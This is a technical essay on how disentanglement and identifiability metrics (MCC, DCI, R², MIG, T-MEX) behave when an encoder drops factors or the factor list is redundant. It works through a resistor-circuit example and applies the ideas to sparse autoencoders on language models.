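# Evaluating learned representations when the number of true factors is unknown

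## Background: factors, codes and what counts as recovering them

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as images, sensor readings or text, into a more useful set of numbers. Researchers often think of the data as the product of a few underlying quantities, called factors. A photograph of a cup depends on the cup's colour, its position and the direction of the light, among other things. If a model has one number matching each factor, people can read its internal state and change one factor at a time. Evaluating a learned representation then means checking how well its numbers match the factors. This requires a list of the factors, and for most real data nobody has a complete one.

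Let z = (z_1, …, z_d) be a vector of factors drawn from some probability distribution. An unknown process g turns the factors into an observation, x = g(z), which is all the model receives. A trained encoder f maps x to a vector of m codes, ẑ = f(x). An evaluator who knows both z and ẑ computes a metric, usually between 0 and 1, and takes a high value as evidence that the encoder has recovered the factors. Because z is rarely known for natural data, evaluators usually test on synthetic benchmarks whose designers chose the factors.

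Three common metrics for comparing codes with factors all require someone to supply the list of factors beforehand. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute correlation between codes and factors after the best one-to-one matching. The other two use probes, which are supervised models trained to predict a factor from the codes. R² is the share of a factor's variance that a probe explains, averaged over the listed factors. DCI is a set of three scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found MCC in 25, R² in nine and DCI in two.

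### A circuit with four factors

Joshi and colleagues use the example of current flowing through a resistor, which dissipates heat and exchanges energy with its surroundings. The observation x consists of readings from an ammeter, a voltmeter, a thermometer and a thermal camera. The four underlying factors are the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V.

An engineer can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately but cannot vary all four independently, because two laws connect them. Resistance depends on temperature, R = R_0(1 + α(T − T_0)), where R_0 is the resistance at a reference temperature T_0 and α is a constant of the material. Voltage follows Ohm's law, V = IR. Once T and I are set, R and V are determined, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom.

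An algorithm that learns without labels is not given Ohm's law, so it may well learn a code that tracks V. That code is correct, even though I and R already determine V. A representation with all four factors and one with only T and I describe the same circuit at different levels of detail. The right level depends on how the codes will be used, and we cannot determine it by inspecting them.

### What counts as recovery

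We cannot expect an encoder to return the factors exactly as the experimenter wrote them down, because the data do not determine their units or order. For example, resistance could be in ohms or kilohms, and could come before or after current. The standard definition of identifiability therefore allows the encoder's output to differ from the factors by a transformation from a class G that is considered harmless. If g is the process that generates the data from the factors, the encoder f identifies the factors up to G when f ∘ g = h for some h in G. This means that generating data from the factors and then encoding the data gives the same result as applying h to the factors directly.

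Three classes are in common use. The examples are codes that an encoder might produce for the circuit.

| Class | Form of h(z) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | PDz, with P a permutation matrix and D a diagonal scaling matrix | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) |
| Elementwise nonlinear | each code is a smooth invertible function of one factor | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) |
| Affine | Az + b, with A an invertible matrix | four different weighted sums of T, R, I and V |

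Permutation and rescaling is the strictest of the three and is a special case of both others. Neither of those is a special case of the other, because tanh T is not a weighted sum of factors and T + R is not a function of one factor. The difference matters to anyone who wants to interpret the codes, because affine recovery preserves all the information about the circuit but may leave no single code that represents the current.

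Proofs that an encoder reaches one of these classes rely on extra information or assumptions, such as auxiliary labels, the order of the data in time, or an assumption that each mechanism involves few factors. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Francesco Locatello and others showed that unsupervised disentanglement, meaning the separation of factors into their own codes, is impossible without built-in assumptions. Each metric also suits a particular class. MCC suits recovery up to permutation and rescaling, or elementwise nonlinear recovery if it is computed from ranks. R² with a linear probe suits affine recovery, and it gives the same score to an encoder that separates the factors and one that thoroughly mixes them linearly.

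### More codes than factors, or fewer

All three classes assume a matched representation, one with as many codes as factors (m = d). A representation is undercomplete if m < d and overcomplete if m > d. Anyone who decomposes a pretrained model has to choose m without knowing d, so the two would match only by chance.

An encoder can produce more codes than there are factors in several ways. For two factors, it might output four codes, (1.3z_1, −0.7z_2, 0.9z_1, −1.5z_2), which are scaled copies of the factors. Or it might store an angle as its sine and cosine. Together they determine the angle, but either one alone leaves two possible angles at most positions on the circle.

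To cover the unmatched cases, Joshi and colleagues extend the definition to subsets. Let S be a subset of the factors. The encoder identifies S up to G if there are |S| codes, one for each factor in S, that together recover those factors up to a transformation in G. The evaluator ignores the remaining m − |S| codes. In symbols, π_J ∘ f ∘ g = π_S ∘ h, where J is the set of chosen codes and each π picks out the coordinates in its subscript. When m = d, J contains every code and S contains every factor, this is the same as the original definition.

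An encoder might turn the circuit into three codes: −3I, pure noise, and 2T. The first and third codes recover S = {T, I} up to permutation and rescaling. Neither the noise nor the absence of R and V counts against the encoder.

The definition as stated selects as many codes as there are recovered factors, so a factor spread over two codes, as with the sine and cosine, does not qualify even though the two codes together contain all the information about it. In their appendix, Joshi and colleagues loosen the rule by allowing a readout function that combines several codes into one factor. The strict version is enough for undercomplete representations.

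What the subset definition delivers is the membership of S. It gives no indication of whether the factors outside S mattered.

### Four kinds of factor list

Whether they mattered depends on how the factors on the list relate to one another. There are four cases to keep apart.

A list of factors is independent when their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, so knowing one gives no information about any other. Standard disentanglement benchmarks sample their factors independently. On the circuit bench, T and I are independent if unconnected outside sources set them.

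In a correlated list the factors share information, but each keeps some freedom of its own: even someone who knew all the others could not work out the last one exactly. A thermostat that switches the current according to the room temperature makes T and I correlated. So does any noisy cause, of the form z_2 = f(z_1) + noise. (The name is a little loose, since z_2 = z_1² + noise belongs here too, and for a normally distributed z_1 its linear correlation with z_1 is zero.)

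Single-factor redundancy means that one factor is an exact function of one other, as resistance is of temperature. If the function is invertible, as with z_2 = z_1³, each factor determines the other. If it is many-to-one, as when z_2 is the sign of z_1, then z_1 determines z_2 but not the reverse.

Under multi-factor redundancy, two or more factors together determine another factor, but no smaller subset of them does. For example, current and resistance together determine voltage, but neither does alone. This kind of redundancy can be hard to see in the data. If two factors are independent and each has mean zero, their product is uncorrelated with either of them, even though the pair determines it completely.

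For the redundant lists, Joshi and colleagues replace the number of factors with the effective dimensionality, the number of factors that can vary freely. If k independent smooth constraints hold among d factors, then

d_eff = d − k.

For independent and correlated lists, k is zero, so d_eff = d. For the circuit, d_eff = 4 − 2 = 2 with or without the thermostat, because correlations don't remove degrees of freedom.

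That definition counts only independent constraints. Suppose we add the dissipated power P to the list. P satisfies both P = I²R and P = VI, but the second equation follows from the first and Ohm's law, so it is not a further constraint. There are now five factors and three independent constraints, which still leaves two degrees of freedom. This calculation requires knowing the constraints. When the factors are unknown, d_eff has to be estimated from data, which is difficult.

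Redundant lists also occur outside electrical engineering. A list is redundant when it includes the same quantity in two forms, such as a position on both a linear and a logarithmic scale, or when a law connects quantities that people usually name separately. Someone who compiles a list of concepts for a language model is likely to introduce both kinds of redundancy.

### When a missing factor costs something

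Suppose an encoder keeps the factors in S and leaves out some factor Z_k (k is now the label of a factor, not a count of constraints). The omission is lossless if the kept factors determine Z_k, and lossy if they do not. For discrete factors the condition for a lossless omission is

H(Z_k | Z_S) = 0,

where the conditional entropy H(Z_k | Z_S) is the average number of bits it would still take to state Z_k to someone who already knows the kept factors. For continuous quantities such as temperature the entropy formula misbehaves (the differential entropy of an exactly determined quantity is minus infinity, not zero), so there the condition is that some function g gives Z_k = g(Z_S) with probability one.

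One variable can be redundant given another without the reverse being true. Suppose Z_1 takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and Z_2 is its sign. Dropping Z_2 loses no information because Z_1 determines it, but dropping Z_1 loses one bit because the sign leaves two equally likely values.

Suppose an encoder for the circuit has only two codes, T and I. Let the resistor have R_0 = 100 ohms at 20 degrees and α = 0.004 per degree. If the codes give a temperature of 70 degrees and a current of 0.5 amperes, then R = 100 × (1 + 0.004 × 50) = 120 ohms and V = 0.5 × 120 = 60 volts. The encoder is undercomplete, with m = 2 codes for d = 4 factors, but it loses no information about the factors because R and V can be computed from T and I.

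The same codes, T and I, lose information if the four quantities belong to four unconnected devices: a thermometer in the room, a dial resistor that an operator sets at random, a current source in one loop and a battery in another. All four factors then vary independently, so d_eff = 4. The codes carry no information about the dial or the battery. If the dial has eight equally likely positions, the encoder loses three bits on the resistance alone.

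In both benches, the codes perfectly recover two of the four factors, so an evaluator who looked only at the codes, S and the ratio m/d would find no difference between the benches. They differ only in how their factors relate, which the usual scores reflect only in part.

A representation can be incomplete even when |S| reaches d_eff, as checking the six possible pairs in the circuit shows.

| Factors kept | How the other two follow | Omission |
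|---|---|---|
| T and I | R from T, then V = IR | lossless |
| T and V | R from T, then I = V/R | lossless |
| R and I | T from R, and V = IR | lossless |
| R and V | T from R, and I = V/R | lossless |
| I and V | R = V/I, then T from R | lossless while current flows |
| T and R | they do not | lossy |

The last pair has two members, the same number as d_eff, but temperature and resistance are the same degree of freedom. This pair also shows why testing omissions one at a time can mislead. If the encoder drops only I, it can be recovered from the remaining three factors (I = V/R), and the same is true of V. If the encoder drops both, neither can be recovered, because recovering each requires the other. The test must therefore use only the factors that the encoder kept. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that judging whether recovery is lossless requires knowing the constraints as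 well as S.

The criterion is strict, so dropping a correlated factor counts as lossy even when little information is lost. If two normally distributed factors have correlation 0.9, keeping only one leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of the other's variance unexplained. This omission is lossy, though the loss is much smaller than from dropping the dial. The criterion also depends on the data. The codes T and I are enough for one resistor, but if the measurements come from many different resistors, R_0 varies, temperature no longer determines resistance, and the same two codes become lossy even though the encoder hasn't changed.

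### Sparse autoencoders and the unknown number of features

In the circuit somebody can at least write the list down. For the inside of a language model nobody can, and the main tool for finding out what is there is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Many researchers suppose that this vector is a sum of features, each feature being a factor that the network represents as a direction in its activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as x = z_1a_1 + … + z_Ma_M, where a_i is the direction of feature i, z_i is its strength, and only a few of the M strengths differ from zero for any given text. An SAE attempts to undo the sum. Its encoder computes m codes from x, most of them zero, and its decoder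 rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = b + ẑ_1w_1 + … + ẑ_mw_m,

where b is a learned constant vector and the w_i are learned directions that together form the dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the codes, which pushes most of them to zero. Their largest SAE had about 34 million codes, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on a token.

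Many papers call the SAE's codes "features". *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls them latents, to distinguish what the SAE has learned from the features that the language model supposedly has. The meaning of "overcomplete" also varies. Writers on SAEs use it for a dictionary with more directions than the activation vector has entries, but these accounts typically allow that there are even more true features, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) points out. An overcomplete dictionary in this sense can therefore still have fewer directions than there are true features.

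The number of features in a network is unknown. The size of the activation vector does not limit it, because a network can use many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions (superposition). The width of the SAE does not settle the number either, because the experimenter chooses it, a distinction that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses. McDougall and colleagues, for example, released SAEs for the same layers of the same models at widths from about 16,000 to about a million. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones lack, and no width so far has been shown to capture them all. Templeton and colleagues say that they have no estimate of the number and would not know how to tell if they had found every feature. They also question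 whether "all the features" is the right way to frame the matter.

The order of a dictionary's directions is arbitrary, and one can stretch a direction and shrink its code to compensate, so a dictionary can at best be recovered up to permutation and rescaling, the strictest class of the three. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives both reasons and adds that, without further assumptions, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data, a limit that recalls the redundant lists. Earlier theorems on when a dictionary is recoverable assumed that the number of features was known. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents a result that drops this assumption and identifies a minimal set of features. But a theorem about when dictionaries are recoverable does not show that any particular dictionary has recovered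 the true features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) observes that nobody can evaluate whether an SAE has recovered the true concepts without access to them, and instead measures whether two training runs agree with each other. Such agreement is necessary for recovery but not sufficient, since two runs could agree and both miss the same feature.

The distinction between lossy and lossless omission also matters in this setting, but it is much harder to apply. When Templeton and colleagues searched their largest SAE for the boroughs of London, they found latents for only about 60 percent of them, although the model can list every borough. They took the gap as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found. They also warned that a concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstructed activations, because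 several latents can specify it jointly. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together specify New York City. This is multi-factor redundancy, the same relation that holds between voltage, current and resistance. We cannot tell from the 60 percent figure whether something similar holds for the missing boroughs, which would make their omission lossless, or whether the SAE has lost information that the model has.

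## What MCC, DCI and R² report when a factor is dropped

It is hard to judge which latents a sparse autoencoder is missing because nobody has a list of the true features. On a synthetic benchmark the factors are known, so an evaluator can remove one from the codes and see how each score changes. Suppose an encoder keeps m of the d factors and drops the other d − m. Each kept factor appears in exactly one code, scaled by a non-zero constant s_i, so ẑ_i = s_i z_i. Joshi and colleagues wrote encoders like this by hand instead of training them, so any misleading score must come from the metric and not from a training failure.

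They also say that a good score should equal 1 whenever the codes contain all d_eff independently varying factors, even if m is smaller than d, and should fall below 1 if any of those factors is missing.

*Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) describes two steps that many disentanglement scores, including DCI, share. The evaluator first fills in a matrix of how strongly each code relates to each factor, then reduces the matrix to one number. If a dropped factor is independent of the others, its column in the matrix is empty. The effect on the score then depends largely on whether the second step skips the empty column, gives it zero weight or counts it as a zero.

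### MCC and its two denominators

MCC starts from the absolute correlation between every code and every factor:

c_ij = |corr(ẑ_i, z_j)|.

The correlation can be Pearson's, which measures how well a straight line fits, or Spearman's, which compares ranks and so is unaffected by any distortion that preserves order. A matching procedure, usually the Hungarian algorithm, then pairs codes with factors to maximize the sum of c_ij over the pairs, using each code and factor at most once. The last step is to divide the sum by a count.

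When m = d there is only one sensible count. Yao, Huang and colleagues, in *The third pillar of causal analysis?* (2025), divide by the number of factors and require the encoder to have equally many codes. An encoder that drops factors breaks this requirement, and there are two natural ways to extend the formula:

MCC over matched pairs = (sum over the pairs) / min(m, d)

MCC over the list = (sum over the pairs) / d.

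Each kept factor has a correlation of 1 with its code, so the correlations sum to m. The first version divides by the m matched pairs and gives 1, while the second divides by d and gives m/d. With ten factors, an encoder that keeps nine scores 1.00 on the first version and 0.90 on the second, and one that keeps a single factor scores 1.00 and 0.10. Joshi and colleagues divide by the number of matched pairs in their experiment on dropped factors. Elsewhere they divide by d, but there the codes far outnumber the factors and every factor is matched, so the two versions agree.

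Readers can therefore learn very little about missing factors from an undercomplete representation's MCC if the paper doesn't name the denominator. This matters in practice because MCC was by far the most common metric in Joshi and colleagues' survey. They searched the Semantic Scholar database for conference papers on nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures, and on causal representation learning, which tries to recover factors that influence one another. MCC appeared in 61 percent of the papers on nonlinear independent component analysis and 29 percent of those on causal representation learning. Several papers used no standard metric and instead reported the value of their training objective or a qualitative assessment.

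Dividing by d lowers the score when a factor is missing, but the lower score doesn't show whether the missing factor matters. The codes T and I from the resistor circuit score 1.00 over matched pairs and 0.50 over the list of four factors. They get the same scores on the four unconnected devices, where the encoder has permanently lost information about the dial and the battery.

Equal numbers of codes and factors don't rule out a loss either. Joshi and colleagues work through a case with three factors of variance 1, in which z_1 is uncorrelated with the others and z_2 and z_3 have correlation ρ. The first code equals z_1, and the second and third codes both equal z_2 + z_3. Nobody can separate z_2 from z_3 using these codes, so one degree of freedom has gone. The score is

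MCC = (1/3)(1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2)),

which is 0.80 when ρ = 0 and 0.98 when ρ = 0.9. The encoder is the same in both cases. Only the factors have changed, and an MCC of 0.98 would pass for near-perfect recovery in most papers.

### DCI gives the missing factor no weight

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposed DCI for cases where the true factors are available. The evaluator trains one probe for each listed factor and records an importance u_ij ≥ 0, the contribution of code i to predicting factor j. With a linear probe, u_ij can be the absolute value of the coefficient on code i.

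Disentanglement measures how far each code serves a single factor. For code i, the evaluator divides the row of importances by its total to get shares p_ij = u_ij / Σ_k u_ik, and computes

D_i = 1 − H(p_i)/log d, with H(p_i) = −Σ_j p_ij log p_ij.

D_i is 1 if code i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all d factors. The overall score is the weighted average D = Σ_i w_i D_i, where w_i is code i's share of the total importance in the matrix.

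Completeness applies the same calculation to columns. For factor j, C_j = 1 − (entropy of the shares)/log m, where the shares are the fractions of the factor's importance that fall on each code. The overall score is C = Σ_j v_j C_j, where v_j is factor j's share of all the importance. Despite its name, completeness measures how concentrated each factor is in a single code, not whether all the factors are present.

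Informativeness is the average of 1 − L_j over the d factors, where L_j is the probe's normalised prediction error for factor j. When L_j = 1 − R²_j, informativeness equals the mean R².

Here is the importance matrix for an encoder that keeps three independent factors and drops a fourth.

| | z_1 | z_2 | z_3 | z_4 (dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẑ_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ẑ_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ẑ_3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

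Each row has all its importance on one factor, so every D_i is 1 and D = 1. Each of the first three columns likewise has all its importance in one row. The fourth column sums to zero, so v_4 = 0 and the dropped factor doesn't count in the weighted average, which gives C = 1. Only informativeness falls, to 3/4. In general, an encoder that keeps m independent factors scores D = 1, C = 1 and informativeness m/d. (Completeness is undefined at m = 1, because the denominator contains log 1 = 0.) Joshi and colleagues prove the result for D and C in the limit of many samples.

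In the preprint version of their paper, the opening figure and the proof show disentanglement staying at 1 even after nine of ten factors are dropped, but the caption to the dropped-factor plot describes a steady decline. The formula supports the figure and the proof.

A decline could still appear in practice, depending on how the software scales the importances. Common software for tree-based probes, such as scikit-learn, rescales the importances for each target so that they sum to one. A probe for a missing factor fits only noise, but after rescaling its column has the same total importance as any other. If the noise spreads evenly over the codes and nine of ten factors are kept, each code has importance 1 for its own factor and 1/9 for the missing one, which gives D = 0.86. With five kept, D = 0.35, and with one kept it is 0. If Joshi and colleagues' probes rescaled in this way, that would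 explain the plot. Whether or not they did, two laboratories could apply "DCI" to the same encoder with five factors kept and get D = 1.00 without rescaling and 0.35 with it.

Dropping a redundant factor can lower disentanglement even though no information is lost. Suppose z_2 = z_1³ and the encoder drops z_2. A nonlinear probe can predict both z_1 and z_2 perfectly from the first code, so that code's importance splits evenly between the two factors. For d = 10, its score is D_1 = 1 − log 2/log 10 = 0.70 and its weight is 2/10, so overall disentanglement is 0.94. Losing an independent factor leaves disentanglement at 1 under the formula without rescaling. The formula therefore gives the lossless omission the lower score, when a test for lost information should do the reverse.

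This penalty can appear even when the encoder drops nothing. Joshi and colleagues tested DCI on a perfect encoder for a list of factors containing both z_1 and z_1³, and disentanglement fell below 1, by less at d = 20 than at d = 5. If the importance for each of these two factors is split equally between their two codes, the formula gives D = 1 − (2/d)(log 2/log d), which is 0.83 for five factors and 0.98 for twenty.

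### R² averages the loss over the list

For one factor, with the best possible probe,

R²_j = Var(E[z_j | ẑ]) / Var(z_j),

the variance of the best prediction of z_j from the codes, divided by the variance of z_j itself. A linear probe replaces the best prediction with the best linear one. Evaluators fit the probe on one part of the data and score it on the rest, then average R²_j over the d listed factors. A kept factor contributes 1. A dropped factor that is independent of the kept ones contributes 0, because the best available guess is its mean, which doesn't vary. The average is m/d.

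A mean R² of 0.90 over ten factors can also occur when the encoder loses a little of every factor instead of dropping one. Take ten independent factors of equal variance and an encoder whose nine codes record all the differences between them but not their sum. A linear probe then explains 90 percent of the variance of every factor. More generally, if the d factors are independent and the codes are any m linearly independent combinations of them, the R² values of a linear probe always add up to m, because their sum is the trace of a projection onto an m-dimensional space. The mean is therefore m/d whether the encoder drops some factors entirely or loses a little of each. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by publishing the R² of each factor alongside the mean.

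Dependence between factors is harder to deal with. Yao and colleagues consider a dropped factor with a noisy cause, z_2 = a z_1 + e, where the noise e is independent of z_1, and a code that carries z_1 alone. They show that

R²(z_2) = [a² Var(z_1) / (a² Var(z_1) + Var(e))] × R²(z_1).

If the noise is small, the code gets a nearly perfect R² for z_2, even though it has no access to e. R² measures how predictable a factor is from the codes, not whether the encoder captured it.

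Their simulation shows how large the effect can be. They generated five causally related variables, passed three of them through an invertible neural network, and trained a model to produce one code that tracks only the first of the three. In the well-trained model, the code explained 99.8 percent of the variance of its target, but also 75 and 80 percent of the variance of the other two, giving an average R² of 0.85. If the three had been independent, a code for one of them would have scored 0.33.

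### The dropped-factor experiment

Joshi and colleagues ran the test with ten factors and 1,000 samples, removing factors from the encoder until only one was left. For metrics that need probes, they trained the probes on 80 percent of the samples and scored them on the other 20 percent. They repeated the procedure for several kinds of factor list.

MCC, computed over matched pairs, stayed at 1.0 for every list and every m, including m = 1. R² followed m/d when the factors were independent. When the factors were correlated it stayed above m/d, since the kept factors partly predict the dropped ones. In the list with a single-factor redundancy, z_2 = z_1³ and d_eff = 9. There R² remained near 1.0 when the encoder dropped z_2 and began to fall only when independent factors went too. Joshi and colleagues conclude that metrics based on regression can detect a redundancy between two factors. (They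 found no metric that did so when a factor depended on two others jointly.)

How reliable that conclusion is depends on the probe, and the preprint describes the probe behind R² as linear in one place and nonlinear in another. A nonlinear probe can learn the cube and should score 1.00 at m = 9, while a linear probe cannot learn it fully but still scores 0.96 for a normally distributed factor. Both scores look like a plateau near the top of a plot running from 0 to 1, but the difference matters when deciding whether an omission was harmless, because a real loss can also score about 0.96.

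### One factor of ten, worked through

Suppose the encoder keeps nine of ten factors, all standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, and the evaluator uses a linear probe. The table compares three ways the tenth factor might relate to the others. In the second row, the factor that is cubed is normally distributed before standardising. Disentanglement (D) uses the absolute coefficients on standardised codes as importances, without rescaling.

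| Dropped factor | Omission | MCC, matched pairs | MCC, whole list | D | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the nine | lossy | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| Cube of one of the nine | lossless | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.960 |
| Correlated at 0.5 with each of the nine, as they are with each other | lossy | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.945 |

Nine factors contribute 1 each to R² in every row, and only the tenth differs.

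For the cube, let z be a standard normal variable. Its variance is E[z²] = 1, the variance of z³ is E[z⁶] = 15, and the covariance of z and z³ is E[z⁴] = 3. Their squared correlation is therefore 3²/(1 × 15) = 0.6, and the mean R² is (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96.

For the correlated list, the best linear prediction of the tenth factor weights each of the nine kept factors by 0.5/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 0.1. It explains 9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 of the tenth factor's variance, so the mean R² over all ten factors is (9 + 0.45)/10 = 0.945.

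The encoder has lost more than half of the tenth factor's variance in the last row and none of it in the row above. The two scores differ by only 0.015, which an evaluator could easily attribute to noise or imperfect training. Their order can also reverse. If every pair of factors has correlation ρ, the nine kept factors explain 9ρ²/(1 + 8ρ) of the tenth's variance. This fraction reaches 0.6 at ρ ≈ 0.64, and at higher correlations the lossy omission scores higher than the lossless one. At ρ = 0.9, its mean R² is 0.989.

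A nonlinear probe would raise the cube's score to 1.00. It would leave the other two scores unchanged if the correlated factors are jointly normal, because the best prediction is then linear.

The 9/15 contradicts a remark in the appendix to Joshi and colleagues' preprint that z and z³ are linearly orthogonal for a standard normal z. Their covariance is 3, not 0, and the combination orthogonal to z is z³ − 3z. The remark supports a claim that a linear probe gives a perfect encoder D = 1 on this list. That claim is still correct, because when both codes are present, each factor is an exact multiple of its own code and the probe gives the other code no weight. But once the encoder drops the code for z³, a linear probe uses the code for z to predict z³, which produces the 0.96 and the 0.95 in the table.

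### Changing the list while the encoder stays the same

Mean R² is an average over the factors an evaluator chooses to list, so changing the list changes the score. Joshi and colleagues kept an encoder at three codes and added duplicated factors to the list. MCC over matched pairs stayed constant, but R² and DCI disentanglement fell. They attribute the fall to the probes having to predict more factors from the same codes.

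That explanation is incomplete, because an exact copy of a kept factor is as easy to predict as the original. Adding a factor to the list lowers the mean R² only if the factor's own R² is below the current mean, and raises it if the factor's R² is above the mean. If a list has *a* factors with R² = 1 and *b* factors with R² = 0, the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each copy of a kept factor adds one to *a*, and each copy of a missing factor adds one to *b*.

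In the circuit example, suppose the encoder has a single code, which tracks the temperature T, and the current I varies independently. The encoder has then dropped the current, whichever list of factors below we use. Resistance R is a linear function of temperature, so a linear probe on the code predicts R perfectly.

| Factor list | MCC, matched pairs | MCC, whole list | D | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
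| T, I | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| T, R, I | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| T, T in Fahrenheit, R, I | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| T, I, I in milliamperes | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Adding resistance to the list raises R² from 0.50 to 0.67 and lowers MCC over the list from 0.50 to 0.33. R² rises because each probe can reuse the same code, whereas the matching in MCC can use it only once. Disentanglement drops sharply because one code now predicts several factors that describe the same degree of freedom. Listing temperature on more scales would also raise R².

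Some benchmarks contain redundant variables, though the redundancy is less obvious than listing both Fahrenheit and Celsius. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated images and videos for testing causal representation learning, with between 3 and 129 latent variables per scene. In the physical and robotic scenes, the simulator samples some variables, such as mass and position, and derives others from physical laws. Whether an evaluator scores the derived variables separately affects the mean R², even if the encoder and scene stay the same.

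An evaluator who knows the constraints could score only a set of d_eff factors that determine the rest. This works for the circuit if the set is T and I. If the evaluator chose T and R instead, the encoder above would get a perfect R² even though it omits the current.

### MIG, InfoMEC and T-MEX

Some metrics replace correlation and prediction error with other measures of dependence. The mutual information gap (MIG), from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), uses mutual information: the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another, I(ẑ_i; z_j) = H(z_j) − H(z_j | ẑ_i). For each factor, the evaluator finds the most informative code ẑ_a and the second most informative code ẑ_b, and computes

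gap_j = [I(ẑ_a; z_j) − I(ẑ_b; z_j)] / H(z_j).

MIG is the mean gap over the listed factors. A factor's gap is 1 when one code captures it fully and no other code carries information about it. If the factors are independent and the encoder captures m of the d factors this way but drops the rest, no code carries any information about the dropped factors, so their gaps are 0 and MIG falls to m/d, as R² does.

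MIG subtracts the runner-up on the assumption that once one code captures a factor, no other code needs to. This assumption fails when the list of factors is redundant. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) notes that mutual information is greatest under an invertible relationship. Cubing is invertible, so if z_1 and z_1³ are both on a list of ten factors and both encoded, each of the two codes is fully informative about both factors. Both gaps are then zero, and a perfect encoder scores 0.80. If the encoder drops the code for z_1³, the remaining code is the only one informative about either factor, and MIG rises to 1.00. That score is right because the omission is harmless, but the complete encoder should also score 1.00.

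Those figures assume exact mutual information. Joshi and colleagues had to estimate it from samples, and found that MIG fell when the encoder dropped the redundant factor. Their estimates may be the cause, since MIG was only about 0.8 in the same experiments for a perfect encoder of independent factors. InfoMEC, a set of three information-based scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness, also penalised the omission, even though it was harmless.

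*Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes* (2021) changes how MIG is normalised to allow for dependence between factors, because the gap cannot reach 1 when knowing one factor already reveals part of another. This suits lists of correlated factors. When two factors are exactly redundant and both codes are present, the second code leaves no uncertainty about the factor, so the largest possible gap is zero and the normalisation would divide by zero. The modified score can also exceed 1 for continuous factors, whose differential entropies can be negative.

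T-MEX, the test-based measurement exclusivity score of Yao and colleagues, compares two matrices of zeros and ones. The evaluator writes the first, V, to specify which factors each code ought to measure. For every code and factor, a statistical test checks whether the two are independent given all the other factors, and the second matrix, Ŵ, has a 1 wherever the test rejects independence. T-MEX is the number of entries in which V and Ŵ differ, so 0 is the best score.

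Conditioning on the other factors solves the problem that R² had in Yao and colleagues' simulation. The well-trained code predicted all three hidden variables, but given the first, it gave no further information about the other two, and its average T-MEX was 0.12. When they deliberately mixed the other two variables into the code, T-MEX rose to 2.00, while R² for the intended variable fell only to 0.94. The code was meant to adjust for one confounder, a common cause of a treatment and its outcome, when estimating the treatment's effect. Leaving out the other two variables was an advantage for this use, and the error in the estimate rose with T-MEX.

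T-MEX therefore does not test for missing factors, because V has entries only for codes that exist. If no code is supposed to measure z_10 and none does, the entries for z_10 are zero in both matrices, and dropping it leaves the score unchanged, apart from occasional false alarms from the tests. An exactly redundant factor causes the opposite error. If z_1³ is on the list, the test for z_1 conditions on z_1³, which already determines z_1. No dependence remains, so a perfect code for z_1 counts as a mismatch. Yao and colleagues define conditional independence through probability densities, which an exactly determined factor does not have, so their score was not built for such a list.

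Joshi and colleagues conclude that MIG and T-MEX do not track effective dimensionality or give stable scores when an encoder has surplus codes. MIG also fails to stay constant when only the correlation between factors changes, a requirement that T-MEX partly meets. R² and DCI disentanglement partly track effective dimensionality because their probes can detect a relation between two factors, but MCC does not track it. None of the 62 papers that Joshi and colleagues surveyed used MIG or T-MEX.

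## Redundancy among several factors and the limits of probes

A probe that predicts z_1³ from z_1 has to learn a curve in one variable. A probe that predicts voltage from current and resistance has to combine two codes, which several common kinds of probe cannot do. Such a probe can give a factor that the codes fully determine the same score as one that the encoder has lost.

### Products and exclusive-or

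Suppose Z_1 = Z_2Z_3, where Z_2 and Z_3 are independent and have mean zero. An encoder keeps Z_2 and Z_3 but drops Z_1. The omission is lossless, because anyone with the two codes can multiply them. But the covariance between the dropped factor and Z_2 is

Cov(Z_1, Z_2) = E[Z_2²Z_3] − E[Z_1]E[Z_2] = E[Z_2²]E[Z_3] − 0 = 0,

and the same argument gives Cov(Z_1, Z_3) = 0. The best weights for a linear probe depend only on variances and covariances, so here they are both zero. The probe predicts the mean of Z_1 every time and gets an R² of 0, exactly as it would for an independent factor.

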